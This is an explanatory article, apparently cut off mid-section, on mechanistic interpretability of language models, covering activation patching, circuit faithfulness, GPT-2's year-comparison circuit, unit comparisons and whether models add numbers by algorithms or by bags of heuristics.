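# Algorithms and heuristic shortcuts in language model circuits

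## What does a circuit study show, and what would count as an algorithm?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and scores every possible continuation. Engineers specify how the network learns, but nobody wrote the procedure that takes a trained model from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures from the network's internals. It usually explains them in terms of circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task, such as comparing two years or adding two numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2020 research programme that described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms.

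Researchers who find a circuit often summarize it as an algorithm, meaning one procedure that gives the answer for every input in a stated domain. In several of the best-known cases, closer study instead revealed many partial rules, several mechanisms working at once, or a route that skips the supposed steps. Other mechanisms did prove general. The difference matters because an algorithm is a much better basis than a collection of partial rules for predicting what a model will do on untested inputs. Most of the evidence comes from models with 0.1 to 70 billion parameters answering in a single step. It concerns how those models work and doesn't establish a limit on what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

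### Inside the model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Much early circuit research used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 100 million parameters. It splits the year 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32" but keeps 1700 as one token. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

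Each component adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. MLP neurons work within a single position, where each fires for certain inputs and then raises or lowers certain outputs.

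The model multiplies its final vector by a matrix (the unembedding) to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the difference between two logits. If the logit for "Mary" is 3.56 higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

The final vector is a sum, so we can examine what each part contributed to it. In GPT-2 small, the parts are 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and the original token vector. The logit lens also relies on the final vector being a sum. It multiplies a vector from the middle of the network by the unembedding matrix, as though it were the final vector, to get scores over words. Applied to the residual stream after some layer, it gives a provisional ranking of next tokens. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and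 Variengien (2023) also applied it to the output of single components, to see which words each one gives the highest scores.

The lens can miss information that doesn't correspond to a word, such as where in the sentence a name stood, and its output for early layers is often nonsense. Even when a vector is readable, researchers have to intervene to show that later layers use what it contains.

### Finding a circuit

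*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the workflow that most circuit studies follow. Researchers pick a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it, usually from a template, and choose a metric for success. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its prompts fill 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and its metric is the logit difference between the two names. Researchers then decide how finely to divide the model, into whole heads and layers or into single neurons, and test the parts.

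The main test is activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, illustrates it with three runs on two prompts. In the first run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its internal activations. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". In the third, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the model carries this information.

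The map depends on the pair of prompts used. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the components that process the landmark, and swapping the English prompt for an Italian one locates those that process the language. Patching can't detect components that respond identically to both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

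The direction of the patch matters too. Copying activations from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs them. If two heads can each supply the answer alone, corrupting either one changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that neither head matters. If the answer requires both heads, restoring either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would make the same mistake.

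A related technique, ablation, removes a component's contribution without substituting a value from a matched prompt. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a typical non-zero value. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name is present but removes the information about which name occurred twice.

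Both techniques disturb everything downstream of the component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the change to chosen connections. For example, head A may influence the output directly or through head B, and patching only the connection from A to the output distinguishes between these possibilities. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for important connections. Their program works backwards from the output, tries deleting each connection, and keeps it only if the deletion shifts the model's predictions by more than a set threshold. On a year-comparison task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections.

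The usual check on the surviving circuit is faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the common form:

F = (score of circuit − score of fully ablated model) / (score of full model − score of fully ablated model)

Suppose the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3.5 in the full model, 0.5 in the fully ablated model, and 2.9 in the circuit alone. Then F = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit accounts for 80% of the effect. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) sets the threshold for a good circuit at 85%, with only 1–2% of the model's connections. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues reached 87%, but they divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's (3.10 / 3.56) without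 subtracting an ablated baseline.

These percentages are less firm than they look. F can exceed 1 if the discarded components suppressed the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences whose openings invite a misreading, reports 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for another, so one circuit missed most of the effect and the other produced more than three times as much. The score also depends on the ablation method. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-scored the IOI circuit by ablating individual connections instead of whole components, the variant closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse set of components and connections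 that recovers much of the performance, under a given way of dividing up the model and a given way of scoring.

### From a circuit to an algorithm

Identifying a circuit does not establish what it computes. In Conmy and colleagues' account, researchers address that question after the search, by forming and testing hypotheses about each component. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed that the circuit finds all the names in the sentence, removes any that occur more than once, and outputs the one that remains. They supported this description with experiments on the separate groups of heads, so it rests on more than a faithfulness score, but it is still an inference beyond identifying the circuit.

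Every sentence in the template has two names, one of which occurs twice, and the repeated name is the subject of the last clause. Three rules therefore always give the right answer: output the name that occurs once, output the name that is not the subject of the last clause, and output the name other than the most recent one. No score computed on those sentences can distinguish between the rules. In "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to", both names occur twice, so the first rule has no name to output, while the other two still give "Mary". Wang and colleagues say that sentences of this kind lie beyond their main analysis. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching results hold for the distribution of prompts tested and do not show how the model behaves outside it.

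An algorithm is a single procedure, stated over variables such as "start year" or "repeated name", that gives the correct answer for every input in a stated domain. The domain is part of the claim, because evidence that a circuit compares any two years between 1100 and 1799 may not show that it compares numbers in general.

A heuristic is a cue or rule that favours the right answer on some inputs without implementing the full rule. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) define a simple rule for comparing measurements as a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one pair of quantities. For example, "the bigger number is the greater length" works for 5 m against 3 m but fails for 110 cm against 1.2 m. In a bag of heuristics, the weighted sum of many such cues determines the answer.

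A procedure that sums cues can still be exact. Suppose a model compares two lengths by adding, with equal weight, the logarithm of the ratio of their numbers and the logarithm of the ratio of their units. Each term is a heuristic if used alone, but their sum is the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, and its sign is correct for every pair. Every component of a language model adds to a running total, so the presence of addition does not show whether a circuit implements an algorithm or heuristics. The test is whether one stated rule describes the total across the whole domain. It generally will not if the cues are cruder, such as "the left number is larger" regardless of by how much. Sasaki and colleagues caution that a weighted sum of cues that predicts a model's answers well does not uniquely identify the mechanism behind them, whether the claim is for an algorithm or for heuristics.

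A shortcut is a route from input to answer that skips an intermediate step the task appears to require. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might first arrive at Texas and then at Austin, or it might take a shortcut from "Dallas" and "capital" straight to "Austin". A memorised table stores a separate answer for each input. To contrast such a table with a general rule, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on a task with two cues. Under one cue, the model had to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed token-to-token mapping. Ablations in six of the trained models confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Unlike the mapping, the copying rule can apply to a token that has no stored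 answer.

All of these can produce the same output on easy inputs. Telling them apart requires either testing inputs on which their outputs differ or intervening on the variables in a proposed algorithm.

### The case that raised expectations

One small network passed almost every test for whether it had learned an algorithm. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained only on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions.

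The procedure they recovered works by rotation. The network represents each number a as angles on a circle, through the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The attention and MLP layers combine the values for a and b by the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. For each candidate answer c, the output weights then compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the correct sum.

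With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, and only the correct c is at the peak of all five waves.

Nanda and colleagues had several independent kinds of evidence for this. The weights and activations had periodic structure at those frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits over all inputs and candidate answers. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others cut the network's error measure by 70%, so those other frequencies were mostly noise.

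Researchers could also watch in the weights as the network moved from a table of memorised answers to an algorithm. It first memorised its training pairs and failed on the rest. The rotation mechanism then grew gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, without visibly improving accuracy on unseen pairs. Accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised part.

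*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, calls the result a "completely understandable algorithm". Wang and colleagues published their IOI circuit at about the same time and took it as evidence that large models could be understood mechanistically. It was natural to hope that pretrained language models, which learn from huge collections of ordinary text, would also contain clean procedures that researchers could extract with patience.

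But the small network had advantages that those models lack. It had a single task to learn and only 12,769 possible inputs, all of which fitted one template. Conmy and colleagues judged it intractable to explain a language model's behaviour on all inputs, which is why circuit studies take one task at a time. Nanda and colleagues warned that larger models use larger and more numerous circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how even networks trained on modular addition learned qualitatively different mechanisms under other training settings, and then looks for a single, more abstract algorithm that would cover them all. Hanna and colleagues applied the circuit method to arithmetic in a pretrained model by studying how GPT-2 handles years, and they placed the mechanism they found somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

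## How do language models compare years and quantities?

GPT-2 small is too weak for most mathematics, so Hanna and colleagues looked for a comparison that might come up in ordinary prose. They chose the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. They varied the noun (120 things that can last, such as a dynasty or a pilgrimage), the century, and the last two digits of the start year, which ran from 02 to 98.

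Many answers are correct for each prompt, so the researchers scored the model on how it divides its probability. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and p(y) for the probability of answer y, then

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY)

The score is the probability a model gives to years after the start year minus the probability it gives to years up to and including the start year. If the start year is 32, a model that puts 88% of its probability on later years and 6% on years up to 32 scores 82%. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts, and its most probable answer was always later than the start year. A model that answered "99" every time would also score well, so the researchers checked that probability jumps at the start year. On average, GPT-2 gave the year just after the start year a probability 6 percentage points higher than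 the year just before it.

The probabilities of end years dropped again 15 to 20 years after the start year. Hanna and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned how long wars and dynasties usually last, so its output depends on both a comparison of years and the typical duration of whatever the sentence describes.

### The year circuit

The researchers searched for the circuit by path patching, using a second prompt in which the start year ended in 01. Nearly every two-digit year is later than 01, so a component that normally makes years after 32 more likely also does this for years between 01 and 32 when it receives the second prompt. This lowers the model's score. They identified seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11).

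The MLPs at the end of the prompt cannot access the start year, "32", earlier in the sentence, so attention heads copy it there. These heads attend to the start year, and applying the logit lens to their output gives that year the highest score of any token. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of years after the start year, while MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8 works mainly through these three MLPs. Patching its routes through them cut performance by 39%, compared with 14% for patching its direct route to the output.

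To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues sent the real prompt along the circuit's connections and the 01 prompt everywhere else. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two prompts, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model now favoured years up to the start year. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases of three published circuits, and this one held up best. These results are good evidence that the researchers found the right components, but they don't show how the MLPs get from "32" to "33 or later".

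### How the MLPs favour later years

The MLPs may use an ordered scale. When the researchers reduced the MLPs' inputs to two dimensions, the start years lay in order along a curve, similar to the circles in the network trained on modular addition. But removing those dimensions changed performance little. In a second experiment, they erased all linearly recoverable information about the start year from the attention heads' output, and the score fell from 81.7% to 64.7%. The ordered representation may contribute something, but most of the behaviour remains without it.

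Hanna and colleagues then examined the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10. Patching most of them had almost no effect. Each neuron that mattered made some years more likely and others less likely, but none computed greater-than. No single neuron could, because the input changes how strongly a neuron fires but not its pattern of raised and lowered years. A start year of 20 requires raising every year from 21 up, while a start year of 70 requires raising only those from 71 up, and one fixed pattern can't do both.

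Each of the important neurons computes something cruder than greater-than. One raises the model's scores for late years regardless of the start year. Another lowers the scores for all years when the start year is in about the last decade of the century, where few correct answers remain. A third has no effect for start years between about 10 and 50 and a distinct pattern of effects outside that range. The combined effects of the top ten neurons roughly compute greater-than. Those of the top 100 or 200 come closer, with a visible step up in scores just after the start year.

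*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the same layer with fewer parts. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output with only a few units, called features, active at a time. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance on the year task. Each of the main ones fired for start years in a certain range and raised the model's output for later years. The transcoder only approximates the layer and didn't recover the full performance.

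Both studies therefore found partial rules whose effects add up. Such a sum could be exact, for instance if each neuron responded to one threshold. But across a domain of fewer than 100 start years, the researchers observed a sum that became sharper as they included more neurons.

### Prompts that use the circuit, and prompts that should

Hanna and colleagues next tried the year circuit on other prompts. For each prompt, they looked at GPT-2's answer and the components it used. The percentages below give the circuit's faithfulness on each prompt.

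| Prompt | Appropriate answer | GPT-2's answer | Role of the year circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | above YY | above YY | 98.8% |
| A price that ranges from 17YY dollars to 17… | above YY | above YY | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | above YY | above YY | 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP and two more heads |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | above YY | YY itself | GPT-2 used other components |
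| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | below YY | above YY | over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | below YY | above YY | over 90% |

GPT-2 also used the circuit for the price prompt, which contains no years, so the circuit isn't specific to dates. But GPT-2 didn't use it for "17YY is smaller than 17", the prompt in the table that states the comparison most explicitly. In the last two prompts, the model used the circuit even though it gives the wrong answer there, and patching parts of the circuit improved the answers.

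The circuit was also active when no comparison was called for. After a short list of random four-digit numbers, GPT-2 mostly continued with a number higher than the last one, a tendency the researchers traced to this circuit. The tendency faded as the lists grew, and at 20 numbers the model chose a higher number only about half the time.

A heuristic appears to trigger the circuit. Wording that resembles a range or a rising list activates it, even if the sentence requires a smaller number. The MLPs could still be comparing the numbers correctly in those cases, where the sentence doesn't call for that comparison. For predicting GPT-2's behaviour, when the circuit is active matters as much as how it compares numbers. Someone who knew only that the model "has a greater-than circuit" would wrongly predict its output for the last three prompts in the table.

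### What the study claimed

Hanna and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's mechanism for choosing a later year lies between memorisation and generalisation. They pointed out that the circuit could be a lookup table, in which the attention heads supply the start year and the MLPs raise the probability of the years they have memorised as later. They doubted that GPT-2 had a general mathematical mechanism, because they had no causal evidence that the ordered representation of years mattered and because the model failed at "less than" and "equal to". But the model did more than recall stored sentences, since it recognised a range of contexts, found the relevant number in each and activated a dedicated mechanism.

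The same paper's abstract also states that GPT-2 small "computes greater-than using a complex mechanism", and the body says that the MLPs compute greater-than. The stronger reading comes from this shorthand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), for example, labels MLPs 8 to 11 the "Greater-Than Computer" in its summary of the circuit and says that they implement the mathematical comparison. It gets the location right but leaves out the qualification. The original study itself reported the partial rules and the failed transfers, so it would be wrong to credit later work with exposing them.

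### Bare numbers in larger models

Other models do not necessarily use the same circuit as GPT-2. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the year task on three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Each model gave a valid year 99.6% of the time. In each, Xu ablated the five heads that attended most strongly from the end of the prompt to the start year. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, by about 5 in OLMoE 1B-7B and by less than 1 in OLMo 1B. The experiment concerns how the start year reaches the end of the prompt, and it provides little evidence about the comparison itself because Xu didn't ablate MLPs.

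The best evidence for a more orderly comparison comes from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked it for the larger of two two-digit numbers. They found that the model represents the sizes of the two numbers along different directions in the residual stream. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two representations add. Six neurons in that layer's MLP then respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and some of them compare the numbers within those ranges. Six neurons in the next layer combine these local results into a signal that indicates which number is larger across nearly the whole range of inputs.

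Here the ordered representation had a causal role, which Hanna and colleagues had been unable to show for GPT-2. Patching along the number directions changed the model's answer in predictable ways. When the researchers patched activations from the pair (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), the model answered 3. The patch had transferred the information that the first number was larger, but not the number 60 itself.

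This looks much more like an algorithm built from local rules. However, Hindupur and colleagues used only pairs of two-digit numbers that were at least 10 apart and had different first digits, so comparing the first digits always gave the right answer. They didn't test pairs such as 47 and 43, where a rough comparison would be most likely to fail. They also say they showed that these components are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are necessary for producing it.

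A model can also represent the right comparison and still answer wrongly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly but scored 50–70% on mixed pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Two of the models nearly always named the second number. Yet a linear classifier trained on the models' internal activations picked the larger number at least 93% of the time. The researchers didn't test how the models used the information the classifier found.

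### Quantities with units

Units make the comparison harder, because the larger number may belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki and colleagues asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on what they call the quantity margin. For numbers r₁ and r₂ with unit sizes s₁ and s₂, and logarithms to base 10,

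margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. With lengths in metres, a centimetre has size 0.01 and a metre has size 1, so for 110 cm and 1.2 m:

- number difference: log 110 − log 1.2 = 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96
- unit difference: log 0.01 − log 1 = −2
- margin: 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The margin is negative, so 1.2 m is longer, but only by about 9%. The first quantity has the larger number but the smaller unit, and these differences almost cancel out.

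All seven models were accurate when the margin was large and became less accurate as it approached zero. The errors clustered where the number and the unit favored opposite answers with nearly equal strength. Closeness alone doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports results for pairs of numbers below 1,000, without units, that differed in a single digit. Llama 3 8B was right 94% of the time when the ones digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit did, although the numbers are much further apart in the second case.

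To find out what drives the models' answers, Sasaki and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predict how strongly a model prefers the first quantity to the second. One regression used the true margin. Another used only whether the first number is larger and whether the first unit is larger. A third used thresholds, such as whether the number difference exceeds a certain size. The table gives the share of variance that each explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on boundary cases, where the margin is within 0.2 of zero and the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller. A negative value means the regression did worse than always predicting the average.

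| Units | Signs only | Thresholds | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric length | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Imperial length | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Metric mass | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Metric and imperial mass | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Metric and imperial length | −0.06 | 0.30 | −0.06 |

The result for signs is striking because the two signs alone don't determine which quantity is larger. In both "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "300 cm or 1.2 m", the first number is larger and the first unit is smaller, so a model that used only the signs would answer both questions the same way and get one wrong.

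The contrast between 0.76 and 0.02 somewhat exaggerates the difference. Boundary cases are defined by a small true margin, so the margin hardly varies among them. The researchers also entered the margin only as a continuous number, never as a sign, so even a model that always chose correctly might show little relation to it. And when both quantities have the same unit, the sign of the number difference is the right answer. A fairer comparison is with the exact number and unit differences, which the researchers also entered as continuous values. These explained 0.06 of the variance, so the coarse form of the cues does matter. Over all metric lengths, including the easy cases, the true margin alone explained 0.69 and the two signs 0.82. However, when a question could mix metric and imperial lengths, the two signs explained none of the variance in the boundary cases (last row of the table).

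In follow-up interventions, Sasaki and colleagues trained a method to locate the part of the model's activations that corresponds to the number difference and the part that corresponds to the unit difference. They replaced the number part with its value from a second question and the unit part with its value from a third. If the new number difference was 2.4 and the new unit difference was −2, for example, their sum would be positive, so the model should choose the first quantity. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the answers matched such predictions about 88–94% of the time in the layers reported, compared with 50% by chance. Interventions based on two lengths already converted to a common scale worked less well.

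So the models represent these differences in a form that affects their answers. But the predictions came from adding the full differences, which is the correct rule, so a model that compared quantities exactly using these two variables could pass the same test. The interventions support the claim that number and unit enter the comparison separately, while the evidence that the model handles them coarsely comes from the regressions and the errors.

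Sasaki and colleagues call their account a bag of heuristics, a term from research on arithmetic neurons. They caution that neither a good fit nor the interventions identify a unique mechanism, and they offer the account as a simplified description that fits the models' behaviour better than exact conversion does.

It also applies only to models that answer immediately. When the researchers gave 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model trained to write out its reasoning first, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as longer. With 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it again converted the first length but merely noted that the second was a tiny fraction of a millimetre.

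## Do language models add numbers by an algorithm or by many partial rules?

People learn an algorithm for addition at school: add the units, carry if necessary, then add the tens. A language model could do the same, memorise answers, or do something in between. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models use a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that models add by rotating numbers around circles, which would be an algorithm. Each group studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

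### A circuit of partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama3-8B bare arithmetic questions such as "226 − 68 =". The model treats each whole number below 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step. They used activation patching to find the circuit and kept only questions that the model answered correctly.

Three attention heads matter for all four operations. One copies the first number to the end of the prompt, another copies the operator and a third copies the second number. From about layer 16, the MLPs at the end of the prompt turn this information into an answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. That score compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so it doesn't mean the circuit answered 96% of the questions correctly.

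The circuit still worked when the researchers kept only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total. They plotted how strongly each of these neurons fired for every pair of numbers up to 300, and used the logit lens to see which answers each neuron made more likely. Most of the plots showed simple patterns.

| Type of rule | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|
| Result range | Fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
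| Operand range | Fires for additions of small numbers, up to about 100 |
| Remainder | Fires for numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | Fires when the second number in a subtraction ends in 8 |
| Equal operands | Fires when a number is subtracted from itself, and raises "0" |

Several such rules apply to 226 − 68. The range neuron fires because the result, 158, lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Rules for an even first number and a second number ending in 8 also apply. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often supply information that later neurons can combine, rather than raising the answer's logit themselves.

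Rules like these could single out 158 even though none of them performs the subtraction. Of the 31 numbers from 150 to 180, 16 are even, and only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8. If another rule favoured results with 5 as the tens digit, 158 would be the only number that all the rules favour.

To find out how common such neurons were, the researchers compared each one with a long list of candidate rules. If a rule covered 1,000 questions, for example, they took the 1,000 questions to which the neuron responded most strongly and counted how many the rule covered. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

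The 60% threshold is generous. A neuron can meet it while responding strongly to many questions outside the rule, and each neuron had many chances to match because the list included ranges of several widths, eleven divisors and a large set of digit patterns. The researchers chose the threshold by checking examples by hand, since nobody knows the true labels. The result shows that most of these neurons have a recognisable pattern, but not that the rule fully describes what the neuron does.

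### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the neurons mattered for the questions their rules covered. They ablated all the neurons that matched one rule, such as "the first number is even", and measured accuracy on questions inside and outside that rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on questions the rule covered, and by less on other questions. They attributed the remaining accuracy to neurons that matched their rule imperfectly and to other rules that supported the same answer.

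In a second experiment, the researchers started from questions instead of rules. For each question, they identified the rules that applied, ablated the neurons that best matched those rules, and checked whether the answer changed. Ablating these neurons reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

These experiments are good evidence that the labels predict which questions a neuron matters for, but weaker evidence against an algorithm. The researchers used the correct answer to decide which rules applied to a question. If a model computed 158 by an exact procedure and then expressed it through neurons for ranges and last digits, ablating the neurons that fit 158 would do just as much damage.

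The researchers also looked for an earlier mechanism that the rules might have replaced, using published checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps. Neurons matching the final rules accumulated gradually. At each checkpoint, they accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. By contrast, the network trained on modular addition had replaced a table of memorised answers with an algorithm.

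But the analysis began only once Pythia had become fairly good at arithmetic, so it can't rule out an earlier mechanism. Even the fully trained Pythia answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly for numbers up to 300, whereas Llama3-8B scored 97% and 96%.

The account explains errors least well. If an answer depends on enough rules supporting it, the questions a model gets wrong should have fewer matching neurons. But when Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama3-8B, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average. Together, the neurons raised the logit of the correct answer only slightly more on the questions the model got right.

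That comparison leaves out the support for wrong answers. A model makes a mistake when a wrong number gets a higher logit than the correct one, so an explanation of errors has to include that support. Without it, the list of rules that apply to a question gives little idea of whether the model will answer correctly.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how models represent numbers before looking at individual neurons. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J because it has a simpler kind of MLP.

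They found that a model's internal vector for a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, where numbers T apart land on the same point. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 6, 16 and 26 share one position. A line and one circle together trace a helix, the shape of a spring, and the researchers also called their version with four circles a helix.

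Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on every circle. For 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total angle | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The steadily growing part distinguishes 95 from 195. Nanda and colleagues recovered the same procedure, known as the Clock algorithm, from their small network, but the periods here suit decimal numbers.

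According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds two numbers in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the end of the prompt. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits for the answer.

Adding along a line is too imprecise to explain GPT-J's accuracy at addition. Researchers fitted a line to the model's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself scored over 80% on those sums. Small errors in position are enough to turn 95 into 94 or 96. The model also represents numbers on circles, and the circles with short periods can correct these errors.

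### How much the rotation account explains

The evidence for the helix is strongest at the start of the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's vector for the first number with the vector their formula predicts. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 increase from the real vector. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

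The formula fits later components less closely. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads achieved 83.9% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs achieved 95%. These figures come from patching in the components' real outputs, so they show where the computation happens, not how well the formula describes it. The researchers also fitted formulas with the same four periods to the inputs of about 4,600 important neurons. When these formulas replaced the real inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

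The researchers showed that the MLPs take in helices for the two numbers and output a helix for the sum, but they couldn't isolate how the MLPs produce it. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network. The fit for the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition, and they think this model likely uses modified algorithms.

GPT-J's errors offer some independent support. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. These errors were no more common when the units digits added up to more than 10, so failures to carry probably don't explain them. The researchers found that the logits explain them better. The logits tend to rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the answer also score highly. Both an exact procedure with noisy parts and a bag of heuristics that was good at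 last digits but poor at tens would make this kind of mistake.

### Rough size and last digit

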